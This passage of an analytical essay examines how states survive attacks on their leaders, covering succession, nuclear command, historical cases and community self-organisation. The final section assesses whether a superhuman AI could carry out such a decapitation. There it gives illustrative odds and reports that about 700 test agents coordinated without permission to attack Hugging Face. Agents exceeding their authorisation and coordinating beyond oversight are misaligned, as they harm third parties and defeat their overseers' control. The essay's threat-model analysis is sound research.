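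Suppose, as an invented example, that a deputy is ready at once, takes the oath after two hours, has working communications after six hours and wins general acceptance after ten days. If these steps run in parallel, *R* is the longest delay that matters for a given task. The army can get orders to fight back after six hours, but a peace treaty that the country will keep may have to wait ten days. An attacker who needs three hours to destroy the air defences can finish before those orders arrive, but one who needs three days to reach the capital will face an army that is under command again.

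Continuity of government means the plans, successors and protected sites that keep a state's essential functions going after an attack on its leaders or capital. Preparing them in advance shortens *R*, much as German stocks of ball bearings covered the months until production recovered.

### Eighteen successors

If an American president dies, the vice president takes over. The Speaker of the House of Representatives is next in line, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate (usually the majority party's longest-serving senator) and the fifteen cabinet secretaries, in the order in which Congress created their departments. The order of these eighteen people is fixed to prevent arguments and takes no account of who would be best in a crisis.

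Eight US presidents have died in office and one has resigned. El Español's *¿Quién gobernaría Estados Unidos si cae el presidente y su Gobierno?* (2026) claims that each handover took only hours, but in 1841 John Tyler took the oath two days after William Henry Harrison died, and his opponents kept calling him the acting president. All nine successors were vice presidents, so no one further down the line of succession has ever had to take over.

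In April 2026 the US presidential line of succession included a vacant post, that of labour secretary, and an acting attorney general whose eligibility was unclear, according to Reuters' *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?* (2026). Since the 1980s presidents have usually kept one cabinet member, the "designated survivor", away from events such as the State of the Union address, although no law requires it. They do not normally do this for the White House correspondents' dinner. On 25 April a gunman attacked the dinner while Trump, his vice president, the Speaker and the secretaries of state and defence were there. The president pro tempore, Chuck Grassley, who was 92, had not attended.

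Suppose that each of the eighteen successors has a 10% chance of surviving an attack on Washington (an illustrative figure) and that their fates are independent. At least one survives with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

One or two vacancies hardly matter, since sixteen successors still give an 81% chance that at least one survives. It matters far more if their chances of survival stop being independent. Suppose all eighteen are in one room and a bomb has a 90% chance of killing everyone there. Each person still has a 10% chance of surviving, but they live or die together, so the chance that anyone survives is also 10%. If one of them is instead somewhere safer, with a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that anyone survives rises to 91% (1 − 0.9 × 0.1), almost entirely because of that one person.

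The survivor must also be able to reach the armed forces. If all eighteen successors rely on one communications system with a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that a successor can command falls from 85% to about 42%. Adding more successors cannot raise it above 50%. With the original eighteen, a second, independent system with the same chance of surviving raises it to 64%.

The real successors are far from independent, because they all work in the same city. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions*, a series of reports by former officials and scholars, judged the arrangements inadequate for an attack that killed several of them. The political scientist Norman Ornstein, one of the commission's founders, recalls in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps* (2026) that it proposed removing members of Congress from the line of succession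 and keeping only four cabinet secretaries. The president would nominate other distinguished people, who could live outside Washington, to join them, subject to the Senate's approval. Congress has not changed the basic design of the line of succession since 1947.

### Other places and other staff

During the Cold War the United States built a military command post inside Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania, and a refuge for civilian officials at Mount Weather in Virginia. The Air Force also keeps airborne command posts, which are harder to find than fixed bunkers but eventually have to land.

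Most government work depends more on staff who can take over than on bunkers. *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), a directive from the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gives departments four ways to protect their essential functions. They can harden the existing site, relocate the staff, hand the work to a different team elsewhere (devolution) or distribute it among several places in advance. Each function has a named official accountable for keeping it going. Some functions must never stop, while others can safely be down for much longer, so in effect the directive sets a different limit on *R* for each function.

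Relocation works best with warning, because people have to travel before the attack. Tidal Basin Group's *Federal Continuity Directive and Continuity of Government*, a consultancy's summary of the framework that FEMA issued in December 2023, describes a shift from relying on warning to distributing operations. Distributed operations are suited to a parallel attack, which may leave no time to move anyone. If three offices already share a job and one is destroyed, the other two can continue without waiting for an order to take over.

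Some of these rules may have changed. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of all federal continuity policies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025).

Congress would be much harder to replace. The constitution allows only elected members to sit in the House, and the House needs a majority of its members present to do business. A 2005 rule lets the survivors of a catastrophe form a smaller, provisional quorum, but Brian Baird, a former congressman, called it "totally unconstitutional" in Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026). A separate law requires special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats fall vacant. Government auditors found in 2024 that some state officials had never heard of the law and others doubted they could meet the deadline.

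State governors can appoint replacements for most senators who die, but nobody can replace a senator who is alive but incapacitated. Ornstein's group wanted a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments to both chambers. Appointed members could start work within days, but elected members would have a stronger claim to represent voters.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that an attack will bring retaliation. In his 1981 article "Nuclear Decapitation", the strategist John Steinbruner warned that command was its weak point, because missiles are of little use if nobody can order their launch.

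Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that either superpower could disable the other's command system with 1% to 5% of its nuclear weapons, and thought that 1% was probably enough, or 100 warheads out of 10,000. Such an attack would destroy the organisation needed to direct the many individual weapons that survived.

He described two conflicting aims. In peacetime, commanders mainly want to prevent any unauthorised launch, which outside analysts call negative control. If they kept the same safeguards in a crisis, an enemy could defeat them by killing the few people able to authorise a launch. They therefore also need positive control, meaning confidence that orders will get through and that crews will obey them. In a crisis, forces all over the world would shift from negative towards positive control, partly on their own initiative, and no leader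 could predict the full effect. A government that expected to lose its command system would also have a strong reason to strike first.

This did not make decapitation a sensible plan for either side. Steinbruner was describing the loss of coherent control, and scattered commanders might still have fired what they had left. Even a small, badly aimed retaliation could have destroyed dozens of cities. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, wrote in his newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that some American commanders had been authorised in advance to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s.

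After 1981 both superpowers worked to make their command systems harder to destroy. The Reagan administration planned better warning and communications. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair studied these plans and the existing alternative channels, and found that the system was still vulnerable to improved Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system on duty, also in 1985. Its designers had begun work in the 1970s, so they were not responding to Steinbruner. But one of them, Colonel Valery Yarynich, later used computer models at a general staff think tank and also concluded that command was the most vulnerable part of a nuclear force, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

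As Blair described Perimeter, in a crisis the general staff would send part of the unlocking codes to a radio bunker south of Moscow, which could then act without further orders. If equipment there detected both a break in contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it composed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting by radio an order that could launch the nuclear missiles without help from their crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

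Accounts disagree about how much choice Perimeter left to people. Blair wrote that the bunker needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers under the Ural Mountains with humanity's fate in their hands. Whether the officers could refuse determines whether Perimeter was an elaborate form of pre-delegated authority or a machine that replaced the leader.

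Each new British prime minister writes four identical "letters of last resort" by hand, one for each of the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. A captain may open the safe holding the letter only if an attack has killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to take nuclear decisions, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026). The letter reportedly tells the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put himself under an ally's command. Il Post suggests the United States or Canada as the ally, while Forces News names the United States or Australia.

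The captain of a submerged submarine must work out whether his government still exists, and do so without giving away his position. For decades, one test was to listen for BBC Radio 4 on long wave, where several days of silence would have suggested a catastrophe. The BBC ended those broadcasts in June 2026, and Il Post says that the navy now uses other signals, including satellites. The letters allow for a very long *R*, because a submarine can wait at sea for weeks and still fire.

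Perimeter and the letters each replace a single decision, whether to retaliate. They could not feed survivors or negotiate an end to the war, so they do more to preserve the threat of retaliation than to protect a country.

### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010 a Polish air force plane crashed in fog while trying to land at Smolensk, in western Russia. All 96 people on board died, including President Lech Kaczyński, the chief of the general staff, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and special forces, the head of the central bank and 18 members of parliament. They were travelling to a ceremony for the Polish officers whom Soviet police had murdered at Katyn 70 years earlier. Investigators found no attack, but few attacks have killed so many of a country's leaders at once.

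The speaker of the lower house, Bronisław Komorowski, became acting president the same day, as the constitution required. Deputies took over the military commands. Komorowski won the presidential election on 4 July and resigned as speaker four days later, before his inauguration. The speaker of the upper house then served as acting president for a few hours, until the lower house elected a new speaker, who took over. The state carried on as usual that day despite having three acting presidents.

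This was an easy test because Poland was at peace, its telephones worked, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who ran the government from day to day, was not on the plane. He had made his own visit to Katyn three days earlier. But the crash also showed that a long list of office-holders gives little protection if they travel together. Two years before, another crash had killed 20 Polish airmen, many of them senior officers.

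Restoring trust took Poland much longer than filling the vacant posts. Polish and Russian investigators concluded that the crew had descended too low in bad weather, although the Poles also criticised the Russian air traffic controllers. Some of President Kaczyński's political allies insisted that somebody had blown up the plane, and accused Tusk's government of hiding the truth. The quarrel divided Polish politics for more than a decade. If an enemy had killed Kaczyński, it could have exploited that suspicion long after Poland had replaced the officials who died.

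### 11 September 2001

The American president and the officials in line to succeed him all survived the attacks of 11 September, but they struggled to communicate. When the first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m., nobody in the White House knew about the hijacking. Most federal agencies learned of the crash from CNN, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks.

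On 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida. *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, follows his movements for the rest of the day. His aircraft took off at 9:55 and turned west at about 10:10 because the Secret Service and Vice President Dick Cheney thought Washington was too dangerous. He landed at an air base in Louisiana, where the room intended for his statement had no telephones or electrical outlets. He then flew to a base in Nebraska with better command facilities and met his main advisers by secure video at about 3:15 p.m., more than five and a half hours after an airliner hit the Pentagon.

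Bush could make calls from the air, but the connections were poor. Amanda Onion, writing for the History channel's website, reports that the aircraft's lines fell from twenty to two as networks clogged, that it had no email and that its television reception was intermittent. Officials also worried about a threat to the aircraft that turned out to be a misunderstanding in the White House Situation Room.

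On 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney was in a bunker under the White House. An officer who was there says in Bunk's *‘We May Have to Shoot Down This Aircraft’* that Cheney was without question "in charge". In law, however, a vice president does not command the armed forces while the president is alive and well. Cheney and President Bush later said that Bush had given permission by telephone to shoot down hijacked airliners, but investigators found no written record of the call. Cheney passed on the permission between about 10:10 and 10:15, after the last hijacked airliner had crashed at 10:03. It never reached the fighter pilots flying over Washington and New York under the air defence command.

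The attacks of 11 September 2001 took 77 minutes from the first crash to the last. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* reports that the rules for getting military help against a hijacking required approval at several levels of government. Surprise caused most of the delay in responding, and no leader had died, so the day was not a test of decapitation in the usual sense. But it shows that an attacker can finish before a government with an intact leadership has given its first useful order. Al-Qaeda could not exploit the hours of confusion that followed, but a state with an army might have.

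### What spare leaders cost

Having several successors survive can cause as much trouble as having none. If eighteen successors each have an independent 10% chance of survival, there is a 55% chance that two or more survive. They then have to find out which of them ranks highest, perhaps without working telephones. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here", although the vice president was alive and flying back to Washington.

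Under the American rules, if a cabinet secretary has become acting president, a Speaker who becomes available later can take the job from him. Ornstein points out that the Speaker could use the threat of removal to make the acting president do as he was told. Some lawyers doubt that the Constitution allows members of Congress to be in the line of succession at all. The country might not accept a Speaker from the opposing party as president, and El Español warns that the rules provide a successor but do not ensure his political legitimacy.

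Giving more people the power to act also gives more people the power to make a terrible mistake. Suppose that each of eighteen commanders can order a nuclear launch if he believes the government is dead, and that in a serious crisis each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of believing this wrongly. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁸ ≈ 0.018,

or eighteen times the risk with a single commander. The formula is the same one that made a long line of successors look safe. Blair thought that nobody could know how likely Perimeter was to launch by accident, only that a crisis would increase the risk, and he wanted both countries to dismantle such arrangements. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the greater danger now comes from countries other than the United States, whose command systems are becoming more vulnerable and who may take risky steps to protect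 them. Dispersing conventional forces under local commanders, as Iran did with its mosaic defence, carries a milder version of the same risk.

Planners also have to decide how much to reveal. FEMA requires departments to keep critical details of their plans from potential attackers. A bunker, for example, loses much of its value once an enemy knows where it is. The United States hid one for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for three decades and gave it up after The Washington Post exposed it in 1992. But a secret plan is hard for outsiders to check. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Tom Pashby, 2026) reports that the British defence ministry, answering a journalist's request in July 2026, had no documents on what the letters of last resort might say, and that the old letters no longer exist. Secrecy can even defeat the purpose of a system.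 Perimeter could discourage a first strike only if the Americans knew about it, but it had been on duty for eight years when Blair described it in a newspaper.

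## How people organise when central authority fails

On 11 September 2001, while President Bush's staff struggled with bad telephone lines, ferries, tugs and private boats took several hundred thousand people off Lower Manhattan in about nine hours. Nobody had planned such an evacuation. The Coast Guard put out a radio call for all available boats, and the crews organised most of the rest themselves. Sociologists who study disasters have found people much more capable than Warden suggests when he compares a state to a human body, with citizens as cells that can do nothing useful once the brain has died.

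### Neighbours and rescuers

Much of this research comes from the Disaster Research Center, which Enrico Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and a colleague founded at Ohio State University in 1963. After thirty years and more than 535 field studies, Quarantelli (1993) reported in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* that panic, meaning wild flight or hysterical collapse, hardly ever occurs. Frightened people look for relatives, dig for survivors and take the injured to hospital however they can. Panic requires a rare combination of a sudden threat in a confined space, a chance of escape, and nobody nearby who can help. These conditions may occur in a nightclub fire but seldom in a citywide earthquake.

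Quarantelli also wrote that survivors typically carry out over 90% of rescues, but he gave no source. The earthquake that struck Kobe, in Japan, in January 1995 allows a rough check. Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto, in *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake*, assumed that collapsed buildings had trapped all 3,855 of the city's dead and all 14,679 of its injured. The fire, police and military services and the community fire corps accounted for 6,187 of these people, so the researchers credited families and neighbours with the rest:

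(18,534 − 6,187) / 18,534 ≈ 67%.

If the buildings trapped only half of the injured, the share falls to 45%, and if they trapped a quarter, it falls to 18%. The percentage is therefore little better than a guess, but under either of the researchers' own assumptions, neighbours freed about 5,000 people or more. Many of the homes were wooden, which helped. Fire crews spent an average of 115 minutes at a collapsed wooden house and 200 at a concrete or steel building.

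Dynes classified the organisations that respond to a disaster by whether they do their usual work and whether they keep their usual structure. A fire brigade putting out fires does both. A Red Cross branch that takes on hundreds of helpers does its usual work with a new structure, while a building firm that clears rubble with its own crews does new work with its usual structure. Strangers who form a search party have a new task and a new structure, and groups like theirs appear after almost every disaster.

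Official bodies also become more flexible. Quarantelli found that middle-ranking and junior officials who can't reach their superiors often take decisions they would not normally take. Problems arise later, when exhausted officials hand over to successors who lack vital information because nobody wrote it down. Too many volunteers can also be a burden. *A Need to Help*, a study of New York after 11 September, describes how they overwhelmed the service organisations.

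### Hurricane Katrina and elite panic

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans. Quarantelli's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, published by the SSRC, argued that Katrina was a catastrophe, a separate class of event from a disaster. In an ordinary disaster most of the city still stands, so victims can stay with relatives and nearby towns can send help. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake, for example, destroyed less than 2% of the housing. Katrina put police stations and hospitals out of action along with homes, and hit the neighbouring towns too. Only about two-thirds of New Orleans police reported for duty and stayed, according to anecdotal accounts.

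Residents still helped one another after Hurricane Katrina. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006) examined media reports and government documents and emphasised this improvised help. For example, eleven friends who called themselves the Robin Hood Looters took boats and spent about two weeks rescuing people from their working-class neighbourhood. They fed themselves and others with food from abandoned buildings and agreed not to carry weapons.

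Many officials believed the city had descended into savagery. The police chief repeated stories of babies being raped in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, and later admitted he had no evidence. Two days after the storm, with people still stranded on roofs, Mayor Ray Nagin moved about 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters. Armed police from the suburb of Gretna turned back people trying to walk out of the city over a bridge. On another bridge, police officers shot six unarmed people, killing two.

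Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, proposed that people in power may fear public panic, cause panic or panic themselves. Fear of panic can lead officials to withhold information, which leaves the public relying on rumours. Officials, who command armed men, may then act on the same rumours if they have no better information. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney, who also writes about "elite panic", adds a fear of the poor and of minorities and an obsession with protecting property.

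Clarke and Chess fairly called their argument "evocative, not definitive", since they collected examples and did not count how often officials overreact. Broken communications could also explain some of the decisions in New Orleans, because a mayor who hears only rumours may act badly without panicking. Researchers disagree about the looting too. Scientific American reports that Tierney's team judged much of it to be people taking food for their families and neighbours while the shops could not take payment. Quarantelli accepted that real looting had occurred, which he considered unusual for a disaster, but thought helpful behaviour was far more common.

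### Ukraine in 2022

Ukraine's central government survived the Russian invasion of February 2022, so the case is mainly evidence of what volunteers can add to a working state. By mid-March, about 6.5 million people had fled their homes but stayed in the country. Humanitarian Outcomes, a research group, estimated that some 1,700 newly formed groups, along with churches and about 150 older organisations, were delivering nearly all the aid inside Ukraine that spring. They housed, fed and drove people, relying mostly on local donations and contacts made through friends and messaging apps.

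Volunteers also equipped the army. In June a television presenter, Serhiy Prytula, raised 600 million hryvnias (about $20 million) in three days to buy three Turkish combat drones. The manufacturer donated the drones, and his foundation spent most of the money on access to a radar satellite.

Ukrainian mayors ran shelters and evacuations. In Foreign Affairs in 2022, Tymofii Brik and Jennifer Brick Murtazashvili credited their effectiveness to a reform begun in 2014 that had given local councils more money and powers. But local leaders are easy to find. In March 2022 Russian soldiers abducted Ivan Fedorov, the mayor of occupied Melitopol, and installed a cooperative councillor in his place. Ukraine got him back in a prisoner exchange, but Melitopol remained under Russian occupation.

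Volunteers couldn't shoot down missiles or run a national power grid. Russia bombed power stations and substations that autumn, and the prime minister said nearly half the energy system was out of action. Engineers from the state grid company and private utilities kept it going, using parts from abroad and a link to the European grid that they had completed in March. The government also had to pay soldiers and pensioners, and foreign states gave or lent it more than $30 billion for this in 2022, about 1,500 times what Prytula raised in three days.

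### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

Sudan is a harder test, because the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, have been fighting each other for control of the country since April 2023. Ministries and aid agencies fled Khartoum, the capital. Neighbourhood committees that had organised protests against Sudan's military rulers set up local volunteer groups called Emergency Response Rooms. Alsanosi Adam, a coordinator of the network, says in Avvenire's *I volontari che in Sudan affrontano la più grave crisi umanitaria* (2026) that nobody in Sudan, however rich, had more than a week's food at home. The volunteers first turned schools, mosques and football pitches into kitchens where people pooled their lentils, beans and rice. They later evacuated civilians, provided basic health care and repaired water systems, according to Devex's *Sudan’s emergency groups are the future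 of humanitarian aid, not a stopgap*.

Adam puts the network at more than 27,000 volunteers in all 18 states. In allAfrica's *Who Speaks for Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms?* (2026), Musab Alshafie Mohamed, who interviewed fifteen volunteers and aid workers for a dissertation, puts it at more than 20,000 in 13 states. Cordaid, a Dutch charity that funds the rooms, estimates that about 700 of them have reached 12 million people, but it doesn't specify whether "reached" means a single meal or a year of meals. About 33.7 million people in Sudan need aid, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN agencies warn 15.4M in Sudan face shelter crisis*.

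Killing volunteers has not stopped the network, though Mohamed counts 140 dead. Adam remembers Abdelal, who had started work with seven rooms serving 300,000 people in South Kordofan. After he was killed, young people opened about a hundred centres in his honour.

Losing money has done more damage. The rooms depend on funding from Sudanese people abroad, United Nations agencies, foreign charities and the British and German governments. American money was especially important, and large numbers of rooms suspended work when the United States cut its aid in early 2025, according to allAfrica's *Aid Efforts Blocked and Weaponised Amid Sweeping Cuts and Army Gains*. A survey in Islamic Relief's *Hundreds of Sudan’s community kitchens forced to shut in last six months*, published in April 2026, covered a wider group of community kitchens and found that 354 of 844 had closed. In North Darfur, where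 famine was spreading, 57% had closed, but nearly all those in North Kordofan had stayed open because donors had redirected money there. The difference suggests that volunteers were still willing to cook when there was money for food.

The British government promised local groups up to £15 million that month to help reach more than 1.8 million people, according to FCDO's *UK boosts funding to local responders*. This comes to about £8 per person. In August, Tjørhom (2026) reported in *Sudans frivillige har klart seg gjennom både krig og store pengekutt* that the volunteers had come through both the war and the cuts.

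A network without a centre is hard to decapitate, but Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms had to build something like a centre to get funding. Foreign donors wanted a single body to fund, so the rooms created a coordination council in November 2023. Its charter gives Khartoum seven seats and every other state one, which leaves the five states of Darfur with fewer votes than the capital. Mohamed found that groups run by women get about 5% of the money and have no seat. By June 2026, rivalries inside the network were threatening its funding, according to Africa Intelligence's *Fractures within Emergency Response Rooms threaten humanitarian aid flows* (2026).

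The volunteers can do little for people who are already starving, because treating severe malnutrition takes doctors and nurses. Adam described a hospital in Dilling where three children died of hunger every day for 17 days despite the volunteers' efforts.

### Baghdad, Haiti and Somalia

Quarantelli limited his comparison mainly to events in which nobody intends harm, and excluded riots and attacks. The looting of Baghdad shows why that limit matters. When Saddam's regime collapsed on 9 April 2003, the police disappeared and looters gutted 17 of the 23 ministries. They took about 15,000 objects from the national museum, robbed hospitals and pulled down power lines for the copper. American troops guarded the oil ministry but few other buildings. Many Iraqis hated the state whose property they were taking, and Saddam had emptied his prisons six months earlier. A flooded city in a democracy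 has neither problem on the same scale.

Other people in Baghdad organised against the looters. In the poor Shiite district now called Sadr City, clerics sent armed men to guard hospitals and told looters to bring stolen goods to the mosques. The same networks soon supplied recruits for the Shiite militia that fought the Americans in 2004.

Haiti's police steadily lost ground to gangs after gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. The decline had already begun, as Moïse had been ruling by decree since early 2020 and politicians had been arming gangs for years. But his death left nobody with a strong claim to command the police. Ariel Henry, whom he had just chosen as prime minister, took over without an election, and by January 2023 the country had no elected national officials. United Nations figures show killings rising from about 2,200 in 2022 to more than 5,600 in 2024, when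 gangs controlled some 85% of the capital.

Haitians tried to police themselves. In April 2023 a crowd in the capital seized more than a dozen suspected gang members from the police and burned them, and a vigilante movement called Bwa Kale spread across the country. Kidnappings fell for a time, but within months the vigilantes had killed more than 200 people without trial. The gangs are also a form of local organisation, as Libya's militias were after 2011.

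Somalia went without a working central government for longer than any other recent state. Rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre in January 1991, and rival warlords then fought for control. In "Better Off Stateless" (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared the last years of Barre's rule, 1985 to 1990, with 2000 to 2005 and found that 14 of 18 measures of welfare had improved.

| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
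|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |

Leeson argues that Barre's government had robbed and killed its own people, so its collapse removed a burden. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and private companies built a cheap telephone service. He does not claim that having no state is better than having a good one.

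Leeson's choice of dates leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed at least 200,000 people while warlords stole the food aid. The figures for both periods are also rough. Some of the improvement came from foreign vaccines and money that Somalis abroad sent home, and Somaliland, in the north-west, had built its own government. The comparison is good evidence that a society can survive for years without a central state, but much weaker evidence on whether it could do so without help from countries that still have one.

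### What local groups can replace

These cases divide fairly clearly by function.

| Function | What local people managed | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Freed thousands from wooden houses in Kobe | Large concrete buildings |
| Food | Fed whole districts in Sudan | Buying food once donations stopped |
| Policing | Guarded hospitals in Baghdad | Fair trials, and stopping well-armed gangs |
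| Medicine | First aid and basic care | Surgery, blood supplies, severe malnutrition |
| Electricity | Sold generator power street by street in Somalia | Repairing and balancing a national grid |
| Currency | Kept using old banknotes in Somalia | Controlling how many notes existed |
| National defence | Supplied recruits and drones in Ukraine | Air defence, and paying an army |

Somali traders went on accepting shillings after the central bank closed in 1991. Warlords and businessmen then had new notes printed abroad. The economists William Luther and Lawrence White found that the notes lost value until a large-denomination note was worth roughly what it cost to print, at which point nobody gained by printing more. Somalis could still buy food with shillings, but savings held in them had lost nearly all their value.

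How long local groups last depends mostly on supplies from outside. Suppose a neighbourhood has food for six days, and deliveries cover a fraction *f* of what it eats. The food then lasts

6/(1 − *f*) days,

which is 12 days if deliveries cover half the need and 60 days if they cover nine-tenths. Pooling food, as the Sudanese did, adds nothing to the total, although it stops the poorest households from running out first.

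Communications matter partly because supplies depend on them. Quarantelli found that runners and amateur radio quickly replace broken telephones after a disaster, and in 1968 broadcasters in Prague stayed on air using hidden transmitters. But these substitutes cannot replace the networks needed for bank transfers. When Sudan's mobile networks went down in February 2024, kitchens in Khartoum had to close because their money came from abroad through a banking app. Some reopened after volunteers got satellite internet terminals.

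Russian troops surrounded the Ukrainian port of Mariupol at the start of March 2022, and within days its people had no electricity, running water, heating or telephone service. They cooked together over fires in their courtyards and melted snow to drink. Human Rights Watch and its partners later estimated that at least 8,000 more people died there over the following year than would have died in peacetime. Shelling killed many of them, and nobody knows how many others died from a lack of clean water, warmth or medicine.

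## Whether a superhuman AI could overcome these limits

Many attacks on leaders failed because the attackers did not know enough or could not act fast enough, as in the failed American searches for Saddam and for Iraq's last working cables. A superhuman AI, a system better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, would have less trouble with such problems. It would help less where attacks failed because of how the defender was organised. Nobody can test such a system yet, so the evidence comes from weaker systems.

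The table applies this distinction to the five steps of a successful decapitation. All the chances are made up, and the human attacker's are the same as in the first worked example. Each chance assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | What mostly stopped human attackers | Human attacker | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the leader | Too little reliable information | 0.5 | 0.95 |
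| Hit him or his means of command | Late or badly directed weapons | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Command fails | Hidden spare routes, and orders given in advance | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No substitute in time | Deputies, successors and local commands | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Political result | People who would not obey | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All five | | 0.03 | 0.16 |

On these numbers, the AI is about five times as likely to succeed as the human attacker, but it still fails five times out of six. Even if it always succeeded at the first three steps, the last two would limit its overall chance of success to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. Someone who thinks a superhuman system could do anything would put 1 in every row, so the reasons for each figure matter more than its exact value.

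### Finding and striking

Human attackers already use AI to find leaders, and a better system would leave fewer hiding places. An AI might not need to find the leader if it could use computer networks to cut him off from his forces.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can attack such networks. It estimates how long hacking tasks would take human experts, then finds the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight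 hours, so the test could no longer measure its limits.

The institute also simulates attacks on whole company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But these networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how such skills would work against defended systems in the real world. A national government has thousands of networks, and staff who can disconnect a machine that behaves strangely. These results are far from showing that a model could paralyse a state. But they date from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

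Russia has already combined a cyber attack with an attempt to seize a capital. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack succeeded technically but gained Russia very little, because Ukrainian officers switched to other channels. Their units counterattacked at Hostomel that evening.

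A superhuman AI might have found Iraq's spare links in 1991 and attacked them too. The coalition had trouble finding them largely because it was short of analysts and time, and AI systems can run in many copies that work day and night. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that they would not need to be superhuman. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

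An incident in July 2026 showed that present AI systems can coordinate in large numbers. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for METR, a research institute that evaluates AI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that roughly 700 joined the attack.

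Parallel attack needs this kind of coordination, which Warden's planners had to achieve with telephones and a target list. But the agents were trying to get past a hacking test, and one company is a far smaller target than a state. Even agents that can divide work among hundreds of copies need something to attack with. They may be able to reach a telephone exchange or a power station through computer networks, but they cannot occupy a ministry.

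An AI would have more difficulty with orders that commanders have already received. In 2026, many of Iran's units were firing on general instructions, which would have remained in force even if an AI had cut every link to Tehran.

### Substitutes and obedience

Superior intelligence helps an attacker least when the defender has many adequate replacements for its leaders. Hezbollah kept filling posts even though Israel knew who many of its deputies were. An AI could identify more deputies and strike them in quicker succession. But it could not remove every capable official, or the neighbours who organise when officials disappear, without attacking much of the population.

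The political result depends on people doing what the attacker wants, so an AI's ability to persuade matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

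The effect extended to behaviour in a further experiment, in which AI raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

Much of this advantage came from the amount of information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. This suggests that the AI was unusually well informed and fast, but had no special power over its readers. The experiment also tested opinions and donations. Giving to a good cause is very different from obeying an unlawful order, and an officer who receives such an order by phone can hang up and ask a colleague about it.

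Persuasion would still help an attacker who needs only one insider. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI could talk 2% of officials into helping it, each independently of the others. Among 200 officials, it would find at least one helper with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98,

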